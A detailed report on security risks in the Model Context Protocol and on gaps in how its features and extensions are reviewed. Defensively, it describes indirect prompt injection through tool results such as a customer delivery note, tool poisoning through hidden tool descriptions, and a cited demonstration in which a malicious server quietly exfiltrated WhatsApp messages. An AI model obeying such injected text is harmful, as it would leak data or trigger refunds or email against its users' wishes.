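# Security risks of tool-calling protocols and gaps in the review of agent capabilities

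## How tool-calling protocols work

A tool-calling protocol is a set of rules that an AI application uses to find out what outside software can do and to have that software do it. The application contains a language model, and the outside software may be a database, a calendar, a payment service or a folder of files on the user's machine. When the model can choose which of these to use and in what order, people usually call the application an agent.

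The most widely used protocol of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), the motive was that every new data source needed its own custom connector. With M applications and N sources, developers faced up to M × N connectors. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), traces this problem to the first attempts to link models to outside data. Under a shared protocol, each application and each source implements the rules once.

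### One request from start to finish

Suppose a support worker at an online shop types "Where is order 1042?" into an assistant. The assistant is the host, the AI application that the worker sees. The shop also runs a server, a program that offers tools, including one that looks up orders. The host connects to each server through a separate component called a client. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host, with one client for a remote service and another for a server that reads files on the same machine. The language model has no connection to any server, because everything passes through the host.

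Before the worker types anything, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. The shop's definition has a name, `get_order`, a description in plain English ("Look up the status and delivery details of an order") and an input schema, which specifies that the tool takes one piece of text, the order number. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026) also allows other fields, including an output schema and annotations, which are hints about behaviour such as whether a tool only reads data. The host gathers the definitions from all its servers into one registry and makes them available to the model. This is when text written by the server's operator first enters the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output.

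When the question arrives, the model has it and the definition in context, and outputs a tool call with the name `get_order` and the argument `1042`. The host intercepts this output and picks the right client, which sends a `tools/call` request to the server. The server queries the shop's database and returns the order's status, its dispatch date and the customer's delivery note. The host adds that result to the conversation, so server text enters the context a second time. The model then writes an answer for the worker.

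If the worker forgot the order number, the server can return a result of type `input_required` with a question for the user. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the look-up fails, the server returns an error message, and the specification recommends that clients pass it to the model so the model can correct its call. Error text therefore reaches the model by the same route as a successful result.

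All these messages use JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format for requests between programs. A request has an identifier, a method such as `tools/call`, and parameters. The response repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error. A notification has no identifier and gets no reply.

Servers may change their tools at any time, and a client that has subscribed to changes then receives `notifications/tools/list_changed`. The message contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the whole list again. Delivery is best-effort, and the architecture guide advises clients to poll as well. The tools page lists no version number or signature among the fields of a definition, so a host operator who wants to know whether today's description of `get_order` is the approved one must keep the approved text and compare. The list can also depend on the caller's credentials, so a reviewer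 with one account may see fewer tools than a user with another.

### Declaring capabilities

Few clients and servers support every part of the protocol, so each side declares the features it supports, which are called capabilities. The shop's server declares `tools`, and adds `listChanged` if it will send notices when its list of tools changes. A client declares `elicitation` if it can pass a server's questions to the user. Clients can fetch a server's declaration with a `server/discover` request, which every server must support, or call a tool without fetching it first.

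Every request includes the client's declaration in a field named `_meta`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires this field to contain the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. If the server needs a capability that the client has not declared, such as asking the worker for a missing order number, it must return an error that lists what is missing. Clients should also include their name and version, and servers should do the same in their results. The protocol does not verify these names, so a server could falsely give the name of a well-known shop. The specification advises implementers against relying on the names for security decisions.

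Extensions are optional additions to the protocol, specified outside the core text. They use the same mechanism, with each side listing the extensions it supports among its capabilities. Under the Model Context Protocol draft of May 2026, if only one side supports an extension, that side must fall back to core behaviour or reject the request. Extensions go through their own stages and have different approvers from the core. They can also define their own `_meta` entries. A vendor can do this under its own prefix to attach new data to an ordinary tool call without changing the core message format.

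A declaration shows only that the server supports a capability. The `tools` entry looks the same whether a security team spent a month on the server or one developer wrote it in an afternoon.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The specification uses a few capitalised words to separate obligations from advice. The March 2025 revision, in the copy hosted by Glama (2025), defines these words according to BCP 14, a convention from internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may set aside if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. MAY marks something optional. In lower case, the words have their everyday meaning. A sentence that uses one of the capitalised words to require, recommend or permit behaviour is a normative clause, and much of a reviewer's work is checking which word each clause uses.

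For tools, most of the MUST requirements apply to servers, which have to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted, so they should not rely on a "read-only" label from an unknown server. Three protections for users are only SHOULD requirements: the chance to refuse a tool call, a confirmation prompt for sensitive operations, and the display of a call's arguments before they leave the host. A host that runs every call without informing the user can therefore still conform if its developers had a reason, which BCP 14 does not require them to publish. The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol tools page already had these clauses at the same requirement levels.

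Even a requirement marked MUST works only if people choose to follow it, and the operator of a malicious server will not sanitise its output. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), quotes the project's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

### Harmful instructions in correct messages

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, which a recruiter's model follows by approving the candidate. The applicant never had access to the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, the form that matters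 most for tools.

In the shop, an attacker can reach the model through the delivery note. The customer writes the note, and the server returns it in the same field whether it reads "leave with the neighbour" or contains an instruction aimed at the model. The attacker only needs to be able to write to a field that some tool will later return. The harm depends on what else the host has connected. With `get_order` alone, the worst outcome is probably a wrong answer. If the same assistant can also issue refunds or send email, the note could trigger those tools. David C's rule of thumb for the impact is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

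In tool poisoning, the attacker puts the injected text in a tool definition. The security company Invariant Labs described the attack in April 2025 as malicious instructions in tool descriptions that models can see and users cannot. Users don't see them because applications do not normally display the descriptions, as the developer Simon Willison explained. A poisoned definition enters the context when the host loads the tool list, so it can influence the model even if the tool is never called. Because the host combines definitions from all its servers, a description from one server can also affect how the model uses another server's tools. The NSA cites a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions alone made the client expose WhatsApp messages without notifying the user.

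None of this breaks the protocol's format. Software can check that a description is a string, that an order number fits the input schema and that a result has the promised fields. A harmful sentence passes these checks because it is also a string. Gaire and colleagues point out that traditional firewalls cannot inspect the intent behind a JSON-RPC message.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data and the database executes it. Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the engine never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model receives its prompt as one run of tokens and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers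 can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to real instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. The rule that servers MUST sanitise their outputs faces the same problem, because a filter can remove a known phrase but an attacker can reword it endlessly.

### From the first release to the stateless revision

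MCP revisions are named by date. The first, 5 November 2024, appears in the copy of the specification on Glama's *Kintone MCP Server* page and predates the public announcement by nearly three weeks. Three more followed in March, June and November 2025, and the current revision, the fifth, is dated 28 July 2026. The maintainers had planned another for December 2026, but the Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026) now gives 30 March 2027 as the target date.

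In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement (2025), the fund's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep full control of its technical direction. The Linux Foundation's involvement therefore doesn't show that an outside body has examined a given feature.

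The July 2026 revision made the protocol stateless, meaning that each request carries everything the server needs to process it. Previously, client and server began a connection with a handshake in which they exchanged versions and capabilities, and a remote server could tie later requests to a session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. A server that must remember something between calls now returns an explicit identifier for the model to pass back. The purpose was to let a company that runs many copies of a server send any request to any copy without shared storage. The revision also gave extensions a formal framework and moved Tasks, a feature for long-running work, from the experimental part of the core into an extension.

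Old and new versions of the protocol coexist. A server may support both, and a client can fall back to the handshake when it meets an older server, so a reviewer has to establish which version a given client and server use. The NSA's guidance and the survey by Gaire and colleagues both describe the protocol as it was before the redesign, although their points about injected text do not depend on sessions.

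Adoption has been fast, judging by downloads of software development kits (SDKs), the libraries most developers use to implement the protocol. The maintainers counted over 97 million downloads a month in December 2025, along with 10,000 active servers. The Model Context Protocol release post (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main SDKs by the July release. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and reports more than 950 servers in the company's own directory. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use MCP. They also don't show how many servers have moved to the new revision.

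In April 2025, Google launched a second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

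In both protocols, an agent can adopt a capability based on a description that someone else wrote and can later change. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The NSA found that servers users have already approved can often gain new functions or access new data without fresh approval, frequently without the users' knowledge, and that this happens during ordinary updates as well as attacks. Anyone responsible for an agent therefore needs to know who examined a capability before the agent could use it, and whether it has changed since.

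## What the standard review of a protocol feature requires

Changes to the core of MCP go through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), in which an author describes the change and gives the reasons for it. The eight Core Maintainers decide whether to accept each SEP. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set out the procedure as it stands in late 2026. Most of the records are public, so a reviewer can often work out who approved a core feature and when.

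Suppose, for example, that a developer at the online shop proposes adding a `revision` field to tool definitions, which have no version number. Under the proposal, a server MUST change the field's value whenever it changes any text in the definition, and a host SHOULD ask the user for approval again when the value changes.

### Proposal or ordinary pull request

The developer needs a SEP because a new field changes the structure of a message. The same requirement applies to anyone who wants to add or remove a method, break compatibility with existing software, change the project's governance or settle a question with several plausible answers. Bug fixes, clarifications, new examples and schema corrections that don't change behaviour need only an ordinary pull request, which is a proposed edit to the project's files on GitHub.

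Whether an edit needs full review is a matter of judgement, and the guidelines advise anyone who is unsure to ask on Discord, the project's chat server. An edit that "clarifies" a vague security clause can change what developers build, yet it needs no prototype, security statement or Core Maintainer vote. According to the Model Context Protocol governance page, maintainers review edits to the documentation and refer significant ones to the Core Maintainers. Anyone who later checks such an edit will probably find only the pull request and its comments.

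Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* allows only Members, who have two or three months of active participation, to open pull requests on the specification. Anyone else has to ask a working group's lead or a sponsor to open one.

### Finding a sponsor

The developer now has to persuade a working group to sponsor the idea. Each group covers one area, such as transports or file uploads. A change to tool definitions would probably belong to the Core Primitives group, which the Model Context Protocol roadmap lists as still forming. Until a group agrees, the text remains a draft pull request outside the formal process.

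Model Context Protocol's *Working Groups and Interest Groups* describes how a group makes decisions. Someone announces the proposal with a deadline at least ten days away for a significant item, or five for a minor one, and silence counts as consent. Any full member of the group can block the proposal with a documented objection, which must offer an alternative or state what would resolve the problem. A block leads to a vote with a quorum of half the active members, and if the vote doesn't settle the matter, the lead takes it to the Core Maintainers. A group can therefore sponsor a feature even if no one has written anything about its security, and a member who objects on security grounds can force a vote but can be outvoted.

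The Core Maintainers can also sponsor a proposal themselves, but the guidelines treat this as an exception, mainly for their own ideas. In either case, one named sponsor acts for the group, reviewing the text, presenting it and updating its status. The table combines the status definitions in an earlier version of Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* with the records the current procedure produces.

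| Status | Meaning | Who sets it | What a later reader can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| `draft` | Has a sponsor and is open to comments | Sponsor | The sponsor's name and the discussion on the pull request |
| `in-review` | Awaits formal review | Sponsor | A place in the review queue, links to the sponsorship decision and earlier discussion |
| `accepted` | Has the Core Maintainers' approval but is incomplete | Sponsor, after the vote | The tally, the rationale and the revision that people voted on |
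| `rejected` | Lost the vote | Sponsor, after the vote | The tally and the feedback |
| `final` | Complete and part of the specification's files | Sponsor | Specification text, changelog entry and, where the rules require one, a conformance test |
| `withdrawn` | The author gave up the proposal | Author or sponsor | The file's history |
| `superseded` | A newer SEP replaces it | Sponsor | A line in the newer SEP that names the old one |
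| `dormant` | Found no sponsor within 180 days | Core Maintainers | The closed pull request, which a new sponsor can revive |

### The prototype and the security statement

The Core Maintainers cannot accept a proposal without a working prototype. For the `revision` field, this could be a modified copy of an official SDK, or a small server and client that exchange the new value. Reviewers must be able to run it from the author's instructions, and pseudocode is not enough. The prototype should show that the feature works as described and reveal edge cases. It doesn't have to be production quality, and the requirements don't include testing it against an attacker.

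The SEP template has seven main sections, including one on security implications, which authors must fill in even if they see none. The project's drafting aid, as copied on Open Skill Index (*Modelcontextprotocol draft-sep*), prompts them to consider new transports, auth flows, data exposure and trust boundaries. For the `revision` field, an honest author would acknowledge that a malicious server could rewrite its description and leave the number unchanged. The field would help only users of well-run servers.

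The content of this section varies a good deal. *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025) has one sentence: "No new security considerations beyond the standard code review process for pull requests." That was reasonable for a proposal about an administrative process. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, which covers installing servers on a user's own machine, lists specific threats, including commands that run without the user's knowledge.

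Under the guidelines, a proposal can be rejected for a weak motivation section alone. They have no such rule for the security section and set no minimum content for it. The sponsor reviews the whole document, but the guidelines don't require the sponsor to know about security or to consult someone who does.

### The vote

The sponsor submits the finished proposal to a review queue. The Core Maintainers choose release managers from the project's maintainers, and these managers order the queue by fit with the roadmap, then by the date each proposal became ready. They publish an agenda two weeks before each meeting. Reviews begin six months before a release and stop at the soft freeze, two and a half months before the release. For the March 2027 release, the deadline falls in mid-January.

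After the presentation, the sponsor opens a recorded vote that lasts seven days. To pass, a proposal needs votes from more than half of all Core Maintainers, including the Lead Maintainers. The governance page lists two Lead Maintainers and six others, so a proposal needs five votes, however many people take part. If five vote against it, it is rejected, and any other result sends it back to `draft`. If the text changes materially during the vote, earlier votes no longer count. The Lead Maintainers hold final authority over the project, and either of them can veto the result.

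Core Maintainers can vote on proposals they wrote or sponsored, because the rules make all of them eligible. Soria Parra, a Lead Maintainer, co-wrote and sponsored the 2025 workflow proposal, which passed 8–0 eight days after it was created. Its file dates the vote to both 28 November and Friday 28 December 2025. The second date must be a mistake, because 28 December was a Sunday. A reviewer can start with a SEP's header but should check it against the pull request.

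### Whether security is a criterion

The Core Maintainers judge a proposed feature by its prototype, its value to people who build on and use Model Context Protocol (MCP), the extent of community agreement, and its fit with the roadmap and design principles. MCP's published criteria do not include security, and its governance page, which covers roles, votes and vetoes, has no separate security test. Core Maintainers cite MCP's *Design Principles* when they accept or reject proposals, but none of the eight principles is about security.

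A few of the design principles probably help security. "Composability over specificity" limits the number of features attackers can exploit, and "stability over velocity" favours rejecting proposals. Other principles could count against a safeguard. "Capability over compensation" discourages permanent additions that make up for temporary weaknesses in models. A maintainer who expects future models to ignore injected instructions could cite it against a protection that today's models need, although this weakness may be permanent if David C's argument is right. "Pragmatism over purity" accepts a "good enough" design where the correct one would burden developers.

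Security can still enter the review through the roadmap. One of the roadmap's five priority areas covers agent identity and enterprise security, so a proposal about how agents prove who they are would benefit from fitting it. Maintainers also complete security training when they take up the role. The Core Maintainers can reject a feature because it is dangerous, but they can also accept one without recording any judgement about its security. A reviewer who needs evidence of such a judgement has to look in the pull request comments or the rationale for the vote.

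Mistakes at this stage are slow to undo because Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle* sets a minimum period between deprecating a core feature and removing it. The July 2026 revision deprecated Roots, Sampling and Logging, but all three remain fully functional for now, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The changelog gives a SEP number for each of these changes, which is the quickest way to find the original proposal.

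### From acceptance to Final

Once the Core Maintainers have accepted the `revision` field, its author adds the specification wording, the schema changes and a changelog entry to the same pull request, and finishes the reference implementation. The sponsor checks that everything is there and sets the status to `final`. The official SDKs do not have to support the feature by then.

The author adds the specification wording after the Core Maintainers have voted on the proposal's description of the rules, and the guidelines don't require a second vote on that wording. The two texts are worth comparing, because a MUST in the proposal may have become a SHOULD in the specification. A Final SEP is not updated, so if the specification has since changed, the specification governs.

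Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) requires every proposal for a release to be Final by the soft freeze and allows only fixes, polish and clarifications after that. Beta versions of the top-tier SDKs arrive a month later, and the hard freeze follows about two weeks after the betas. After the hard freeze, only critical security fixes and defects serious enough to block the release can change the text, and each change needs a vote of all the Core Maintainers. Developers who first try a feature in a beta therefore have about two weeks to report an ordinary design problem in time for it to be fixed before the release.

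### Conformance tests

A conformance test automatically checks that software behaves as a normative clause specifies. SEP-2484, Model Context Protocol's *Require Conformance Tests for Standards Track SEPs to Reach Final Status*, made such tests a condition of Final status. SDK developers had been translating English prose into code and sometimes reached different results. The project also grades SDKs by the share of tests they pass, 100% for the top tier and 80% for the second, and those grades would mean little if the tests lagged behind the specification.

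Before the `revision` field can become Final, someone has to write a test scenario for it, and the reference implementation has to pass it. A traceability file accompanies the scenario, with a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal's specification section. Each row contains either a check or a documented reason for leaving the clause out. MAY clauses need no row. Failing a SHOULD check produces only a warning.

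A test can check one of the shop's two rules by fetching the tool list, changing a description, fetching the list again and comparing the number. It cannot check the other rule, that the host asks the user for approval, because that happens on the user's screen and not in any protocol message. The author could exclude that rule as not observable through the protocol, and would only have to write down the reason. Observable behaviour that the test software cannot yet check falls in a separate category, and those exclusions should link to an open issue.

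The sponsor decides which sentences count as normative and confirms that the file is complete, while the conformance repository's maintainers review the test code. SEP-2484 rejects letting those maintainers judge whether the coverage is sufficient, arguing that nobody elected them to approve specification changes. Completeness is a modest standard because a file full of exclusions can meet it. SEP-2484 gives the example of a proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, and advises the sponsor to push back if the test's author stopped early. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a third party's summary of the official files, lists one tested requirement and four excluded ones for SEP-837.

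SEPs don't need a test if they are informational, concern the project's own processes, or change nothing observable. The last group includes clarifications, schema notes that don't affect validation, and security recommendations about hardening an implementation. This makes sense for tests that examine messages, HTTP behaviour and the output of local programs. But many protections against prompt injection, such as confirmation prompts, work inside the host, which they don't examine. The consent dialogs in the proposal on local servers also work there. That proposal is Final, and its reference implementation section contains only "N/A".

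SEP-2484 requires no security tests beyond those that a feature's own MUST clauses call for. If those clauses include no security requirements, the feature can pass every test and still be easy to abuse.

### Features that passed under older rules

Many core features reached users before these rules existed. The specification already included the tools page in March 2025, while the proposal that set up the project's governance dates from July 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol index of SEPs. The basic tool call therefore appears never to have gone through the procedure as a new feature, although later changes to it have.

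The workflow that Cooper and Soria Parra introduced in November 2025 let a single maintainer sponsor a proposal without a working group's agreement. Under the earlier version of the guidelines, the Core Maintainers reviewed proposals at meetings every two weeks, and there was no seven-day vote. SEP-2484 dates from March 2026 and is not retroactive, so a feature that became Final before it took effect may have no conformance test.

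The March 2027 release will include both previously and newly accepted proposals. According to the roadmap, those the Core Maintainers have already accepted stay accepted but must be Final by the soft freeze. Proposals still waiting for review need a sponsoring group and a place in the queue before they go further.

### The Security Interest Group

The Model Context Protocol project has a Security Interest Group that anyone can join. Under its current charter, the group is "the first stop for MCP-specific security topics". Its participants vet incoming threats, security-relevant proposals and questions about disclosure, then pass valid ones to the responsible working group or SEP. They also maintain a shared threat model and write the project's security best-practice guidance.

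The Security Interest Group's scope includes what should happen when a server's tools change after a user has approved them, which is the problem behind the `revision` field. The first version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, from June 2026, listed that question as open, with nobody assigned to lead the work. The group's scope also covers server identity, software package integrity and tamper-evident records of tool calls. Other groups are responsible for authorization, connection encryption, tool annotation design and running the server registry. A feature that touches several of these areas needs attention from several groups, and the Security Interest Group mostly contributes requirements or threat information to the others.

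The Security Interest Group cannot block a proposal. Interest groups work by rough consensus, and their output is non-binding. The SEP guidelines include no step for sending proposals to the group, so a feature can become Final without the group discussing it. The June charter names Den Delimarsky and Paul Carleton, both of Anthropic, as the group's facilitators. Unlike the group, both can vote on SEPs as Core Maintainers, and Delimarsky can also veto them as a Lead Maintainer.

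In June the charter tasked the group with reviewing security-relevant proposals and set a 45-minute call every two weeks. The current charter makes the calls monthly and emphasizes sorting topics and handing them on. The group publishes its meeting notes on GitHub. A SEP's header has no field for a security review, so anyone checking whether the group considered a feature has to search those notes.

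## How features reach users with less review

A core feature needs a sponsor, a working prototype and a recorded vote of the Core Maintainers before it enters the specification. An extension can reach users with one such vote or none, and its text can usually change afterwards without another vote. When a vendor says the MCP project approved a capability, a reviewer has to find out which text the project approved and when.

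### Tracing a capability to its route

In the declarations that clients and servers exchange, core features such as `tools` have separate entries, while extensions share a field named `extensions`. Each extension's identifier consists of a prefix and a name. Official extensions use the prefix `io.modelcontextprotocol`. Other developers use a domain name they own, reversed, so the online shop's parcel-tracking extension might be `com.example/parcels`.

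The prefix does not prove that either side owns the domain, because negotiation only compares identifiers. The official prefix also covers work that needs no vote. In *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP*, Delimarsky and St. Charles (2026) presented an extension called `io.modelcontextprotocol/files` in November 2026. It was still Experimental and had no reference implementation, because they expected much of the design to change once people connected it to real storage services. They also expected it to become stable before the end of the year.

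The tables in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* are the best reference for an official extension's stage. The project's repositories have directories named `experimental`, `beta` and `stable`, but some older repositories are still moving to that layout. Once the reviewer knows the stage, they still need the SEP, the date of the vote and any edits since then.

Some capabilities don't appear under `extensions`. A few clients have proprietary features, such as custom interface systems, that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) underneath. The maintainers wrote on the MCP blog that they don't necessarily consider these to be extensions, and the project's review doesn't cover them.

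| Route | Approval from the MCP project | What may change afterwards | Notice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental extension | No SEP. A working group or interest group must be associated with it | Anything, at any time | The repository and package names must show the status |
| Beta extension | One SEP | Additions and, rarely, breaking changes, if the Extension Maintainers approve | For breaking changes, an announcement in the group and a changelog entry |
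| Stable extension | A second SEP | Nothing in a published revision. The Extension Maintainers approve changes for the next one | A dated revision |
| Third-party extension | None | Whatever its owner decides | Whatever its owner publishes |
| Extension on an older protocol revision | Whatever the extension itself received | The same as for the extension's stage | An entry in the handshake that the published schema does not contain |
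| Proprietary client feature | None | Whatever the vendor decides | Whatever the vendor publishes |

The last column covers developers because the extension rules don't require anyone to inform end users. A declaration has no field for the stage, and hosts don't have to display it. The worker at the shop would see only that the assistant can now do something new.

### From one vote to two

These rules are recent. An early Model Context Protocol rules page left even the first review of an extension to the maintainers of its repository. *Extensions* (SEP-2133; Alexander, 2025) gave that first review to the Core Maintainers and divided the project's extensions into official and experimental ones. A single SEP made an extension official, and its repository's maintainers could then publish new versions whenever they liked. The proposal recommended version numbers but didn't specify how they should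 work.

The file for SEP-2133 is a poor record of its review. Its status is Final, yet the sponsor field reads "None (seeking sponsor)" and the reference implementation section reads "To be provided." Its creation date, 21 January 2025, is probably a year too early, because SEP numbers come from pull requests and the Model Context Protocol index dates SEP-2127 to 21 January 2026. The pull request may well name a sponsor, but the file does not.

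SEP-3392, from September 2026, replaced the two classes with the three stages. An extension starts as Experimental and enters Beta when the Core Maintainers accept a SEP for it, which requires a reference implementation in an official SDK. During Beta, its maintainers keep a public list of implementations and feedback they receive. The extension becomes Stable when the Core Maintainers accept a second SEP. By then it must have a conformance scenario and two independent implementations, a client and a server, that work together. An extension in Beta can also move into the core through an ordinary core proposal. The Core Maintainers can waive Beta by a recorded vote, so the file extension needs either two SEPs or a waiver to become Stable by the end of the year.

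The most useful change for reviewers is that nobody may edit a published Stable revision, so an approval can refer to a text that will stay the same. Each Stable revision belongs to a revision of the core protocol, and later changes stay in a draft directory until the next core revision. If the shop's client and server agree on the July 2026 protocol, they get the extension as published for July 2026, even if its maintainers have drafted changes since.

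The Model Context Protocol project now plans two core releases a year, so a correction to a Stable extension could take about six months to take effect. *MCP Extensions* mentions no exception for security fixes. An operator who learns of a design flaw may have to switch the extension off until a fix takes effect.

Under SEP-3392, the Core Maintainers approve an extension's moves between stages, but its Extension Maintainers still approve all other changes. An extension needs only one Extension Maintainer, so one person's approval can be enough to change it, even when it is Stable. Changes to Stable extensions take effect on the date of a core release, but they don't go through the votes that core changes in the same release must pass.

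Neither set of rules covers security in much detail. SEP-2133 requires extensions to follow best practice in the area they extend, and recommends that clients and servers treat new fields as untrusted. The additional evidence for Stable is about whether implementations work together.

Labels from before September 2026 need some care. The MCP Apps extension lets servers display charts, forms and other interactive elements inside a conversation. A copy of its repository on the website of Socket, a software security company, marks the extension's text of 26 January 2026 as "Stable". That label doesn't show that the extension passed two votes, because it is eight months older than the "Stable" stage.

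### What an approval of the identifier misses

Many organisations would naturally approve extensions by listing the identifiers their agents may use. Under SEP-2133, such a list gave some protection because a breaking change had to come with a new identifier, such as one ending in `-v2`. A breaking change makes existing software fail or behave incorrectly, for example by removing a field, changing its type, adding a required field, or altering what an existing field means.

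Under the current rules, breaking changes keep the old identifier. Developers choose a new one only if the old and new behaviour must coexist under the same protocol revision.

Suppose the shop has approved a Beta extension that lets a server attach a short note to a tool result for the worker to read. The extension's maintainers later decide that hosts should also pass the note to the model. This is a breaking change because it alters what an existing field means. The old rule would have required a new identifier, so the shop's list would have excluded the new version until someone reviewed it. Under the current rule, the identifier still matches the one on the list, even though the note now gives server text another way to reach the model.

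SEP-3392 provides a partial substitute. When an Experimental or Beta extension makes a breaking change, its developers should add or increase a `revision` string in the settings that each side declares. Software that receives a revision it doesn't recognize should leave the extension off. This prevents mismatches between old and new software, but it doesn't return the decision to the shop. If the developers of the shop's client and server both update their software, both sides will support the new revision and switch it on, and a list of only the extension identifiers would look the same as before.

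Promoting an extension into the core could cause a worse surprise, because the feature then becomes core behaviour for every request that declares the core revision that includes it, or a later one, whether or not anyone advertises the extension. An organisation that had blocked the extension's identifier would find after an upgrade that the block no longer worked. An upgrade can also change a Stable extension, because the protocol revision determines which text applies. An extension also keeps the same identifier when it moves between stages.

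The old rule also had a weakness. If the maintainers had kept the existing note and added a second, optional one for the model, older software would have continued to work, so the change would not have been breaking and the identifier would have stayed the same under either rule. A breaking change is defined by compatibility, but a compatible addition can matter more for security than a renamed field. An earlier version of the rules, Model Context Protocol's *Extensions Overview*, also advised developers to use flags or version settings where they could and to change the identifier only if a break was unavoidable.

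Permanent identifiers save developers work. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, complained about the old rule because every new identifier forced developers to update their code. But the change gives reviewers more work, because they now have to approve a particular text as well as a name.

### Third-party extensions and older revisions

Anyone can write an extension under their own domain. SEP-2133 calls these unofficial extensions and leaves their governance to whoever wrote them. They need no SEP, group, prototype or public record. Almost the only requirement the project places on them is its trademark policy, which forbids third parties from using the MCP name in a way that implies endorsement.

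In the protocol's messages, third-party extensions have the same format as official ones. *Capability Extensions*, part of the Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK documentation, gives `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks` and `com.example/feature` as examples of entries in the same field. A third-party extension isn't necessarily less safe, since a bank's security team might examine its own extension more thoroughly than the Core Maintainers examine an official one. But an outsider would have to ask the bank for evidence of that review.

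Extensions are harder to check on older protocol revisions. They became an official part of MCP only in July 2026, but the Agentic AI Foundation notes that they had existed before then without much structure. Many clients and servers were already negotiating them during the old handshake, and the examples in SEP-2133 use the June 2025 protocol version.

The published schemas for those older versions do not contain the `extensions` field. These schemas are machine-readable descriptions of each message. Software can conform without supporting the field, though the project encourages SDK developers to include it. A reviewer who checks a handshake against the November 2025 schema therefore can't tell whether an extension entry is valid or what it enables. The reviewer would have to consult the extension's own text, which may not cover the older protocol. The file extension, for instance, works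 only with the July 2026 revision and later.

### Tasks, before and after the redesign

Tasks is a feature for tool calls that take too long to wait for. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* gives the example of a report that a server has to research, analyse, write and format. The server returns a handle straight away, and the client uses it to ask for the result later.

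The original proposal, SEP-1686, dates from 20 October 2025. The core specification of 25 November included the feature and marked it as experimental. This label differed from today's Experimental stage because the feature was part of the core and had its own SEP.

The original tasks proposal passed review, but Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension* describes several problems that developers ran into when they implemented it. A client had to fetch the tool list before it could know whether a tool accepted tasks. The method for collecting a result could block until the whole job finished, which undermined the purpose of tasks. Another method listed existing tasks, but servers often had no safe way to determine which tasks belonged to which caller.

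*Tasks Extension* (SEP-2663, April 2026) removed Tasks from the core specification, dropped the blocking and listing methods, and let the server decide when to create a task. Messages in the new format are incompatible with the November 2025 version, so an SDK that supports both has to implement them side by side. As an extension, Tasks could change "without being constrained by the core specification's release cadence". The plan is to return it to the core once it is stable and widely used.

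For part of 2026, the project's own pages gave conflicting accounts of the status of Tasks. *Extensions Overview* listed it with the official extensions. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Tasks Extension (Experimental)*, the introduction to the Tasks repository, said it was "not an official extension" and that the developers might discontinue it. The Model Context Protocol documentation page for Tasks linked to a repository named `experimental-ext-tasks`. Model Context Protocol's *Experimental Features*, part of the Python SDK's documentation, said that Tasks had been removed from the specification and would probably return as an extension in a future release. Zuplo's *Versions and governance*, a glossary from an API management company, noted the conflict between the overview and the repository.

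Late editing probably explains most of this. The repository's introduction also mentions that work on the SEP-2663 changes was still under way, so the repository may have been out of date. Even so, two careful reviewers could have read different official pages and reached opposite conclusions. The identifier would not have helped them, because the repository, the documentation and the SEP all used `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks`.

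SEP-2663 is now Final, which means the Core Maintainers accepted a design for the extension, but that status doesn't show which text a given product follows. An earlier draft, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, has the same identifier and the same empty settings as the accepted proposal. But when a client lacks a required capability, the draft's error code is -32003, and the accepted proposal's is -32021. A client written for one text might not recognise the error from a server written for the other, even though their declarations would be identical. This mismatch is minor, but the declarations wouldn't reveal a more serious one either.

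SEP-2133 required a reference implementation in an official SDK before the Core Maintainers could review an extension, but SEP-2663 names only mcpkit, a third-party library. There may have been an official implementation that the file doesn't mention. According to *Upstash ships MCP Tasks and Events before the clients support them* (2026), an article on the API catalogue APIs.io, only the C# and Rust SDKs had released support for Tasks by 7 October 2026.

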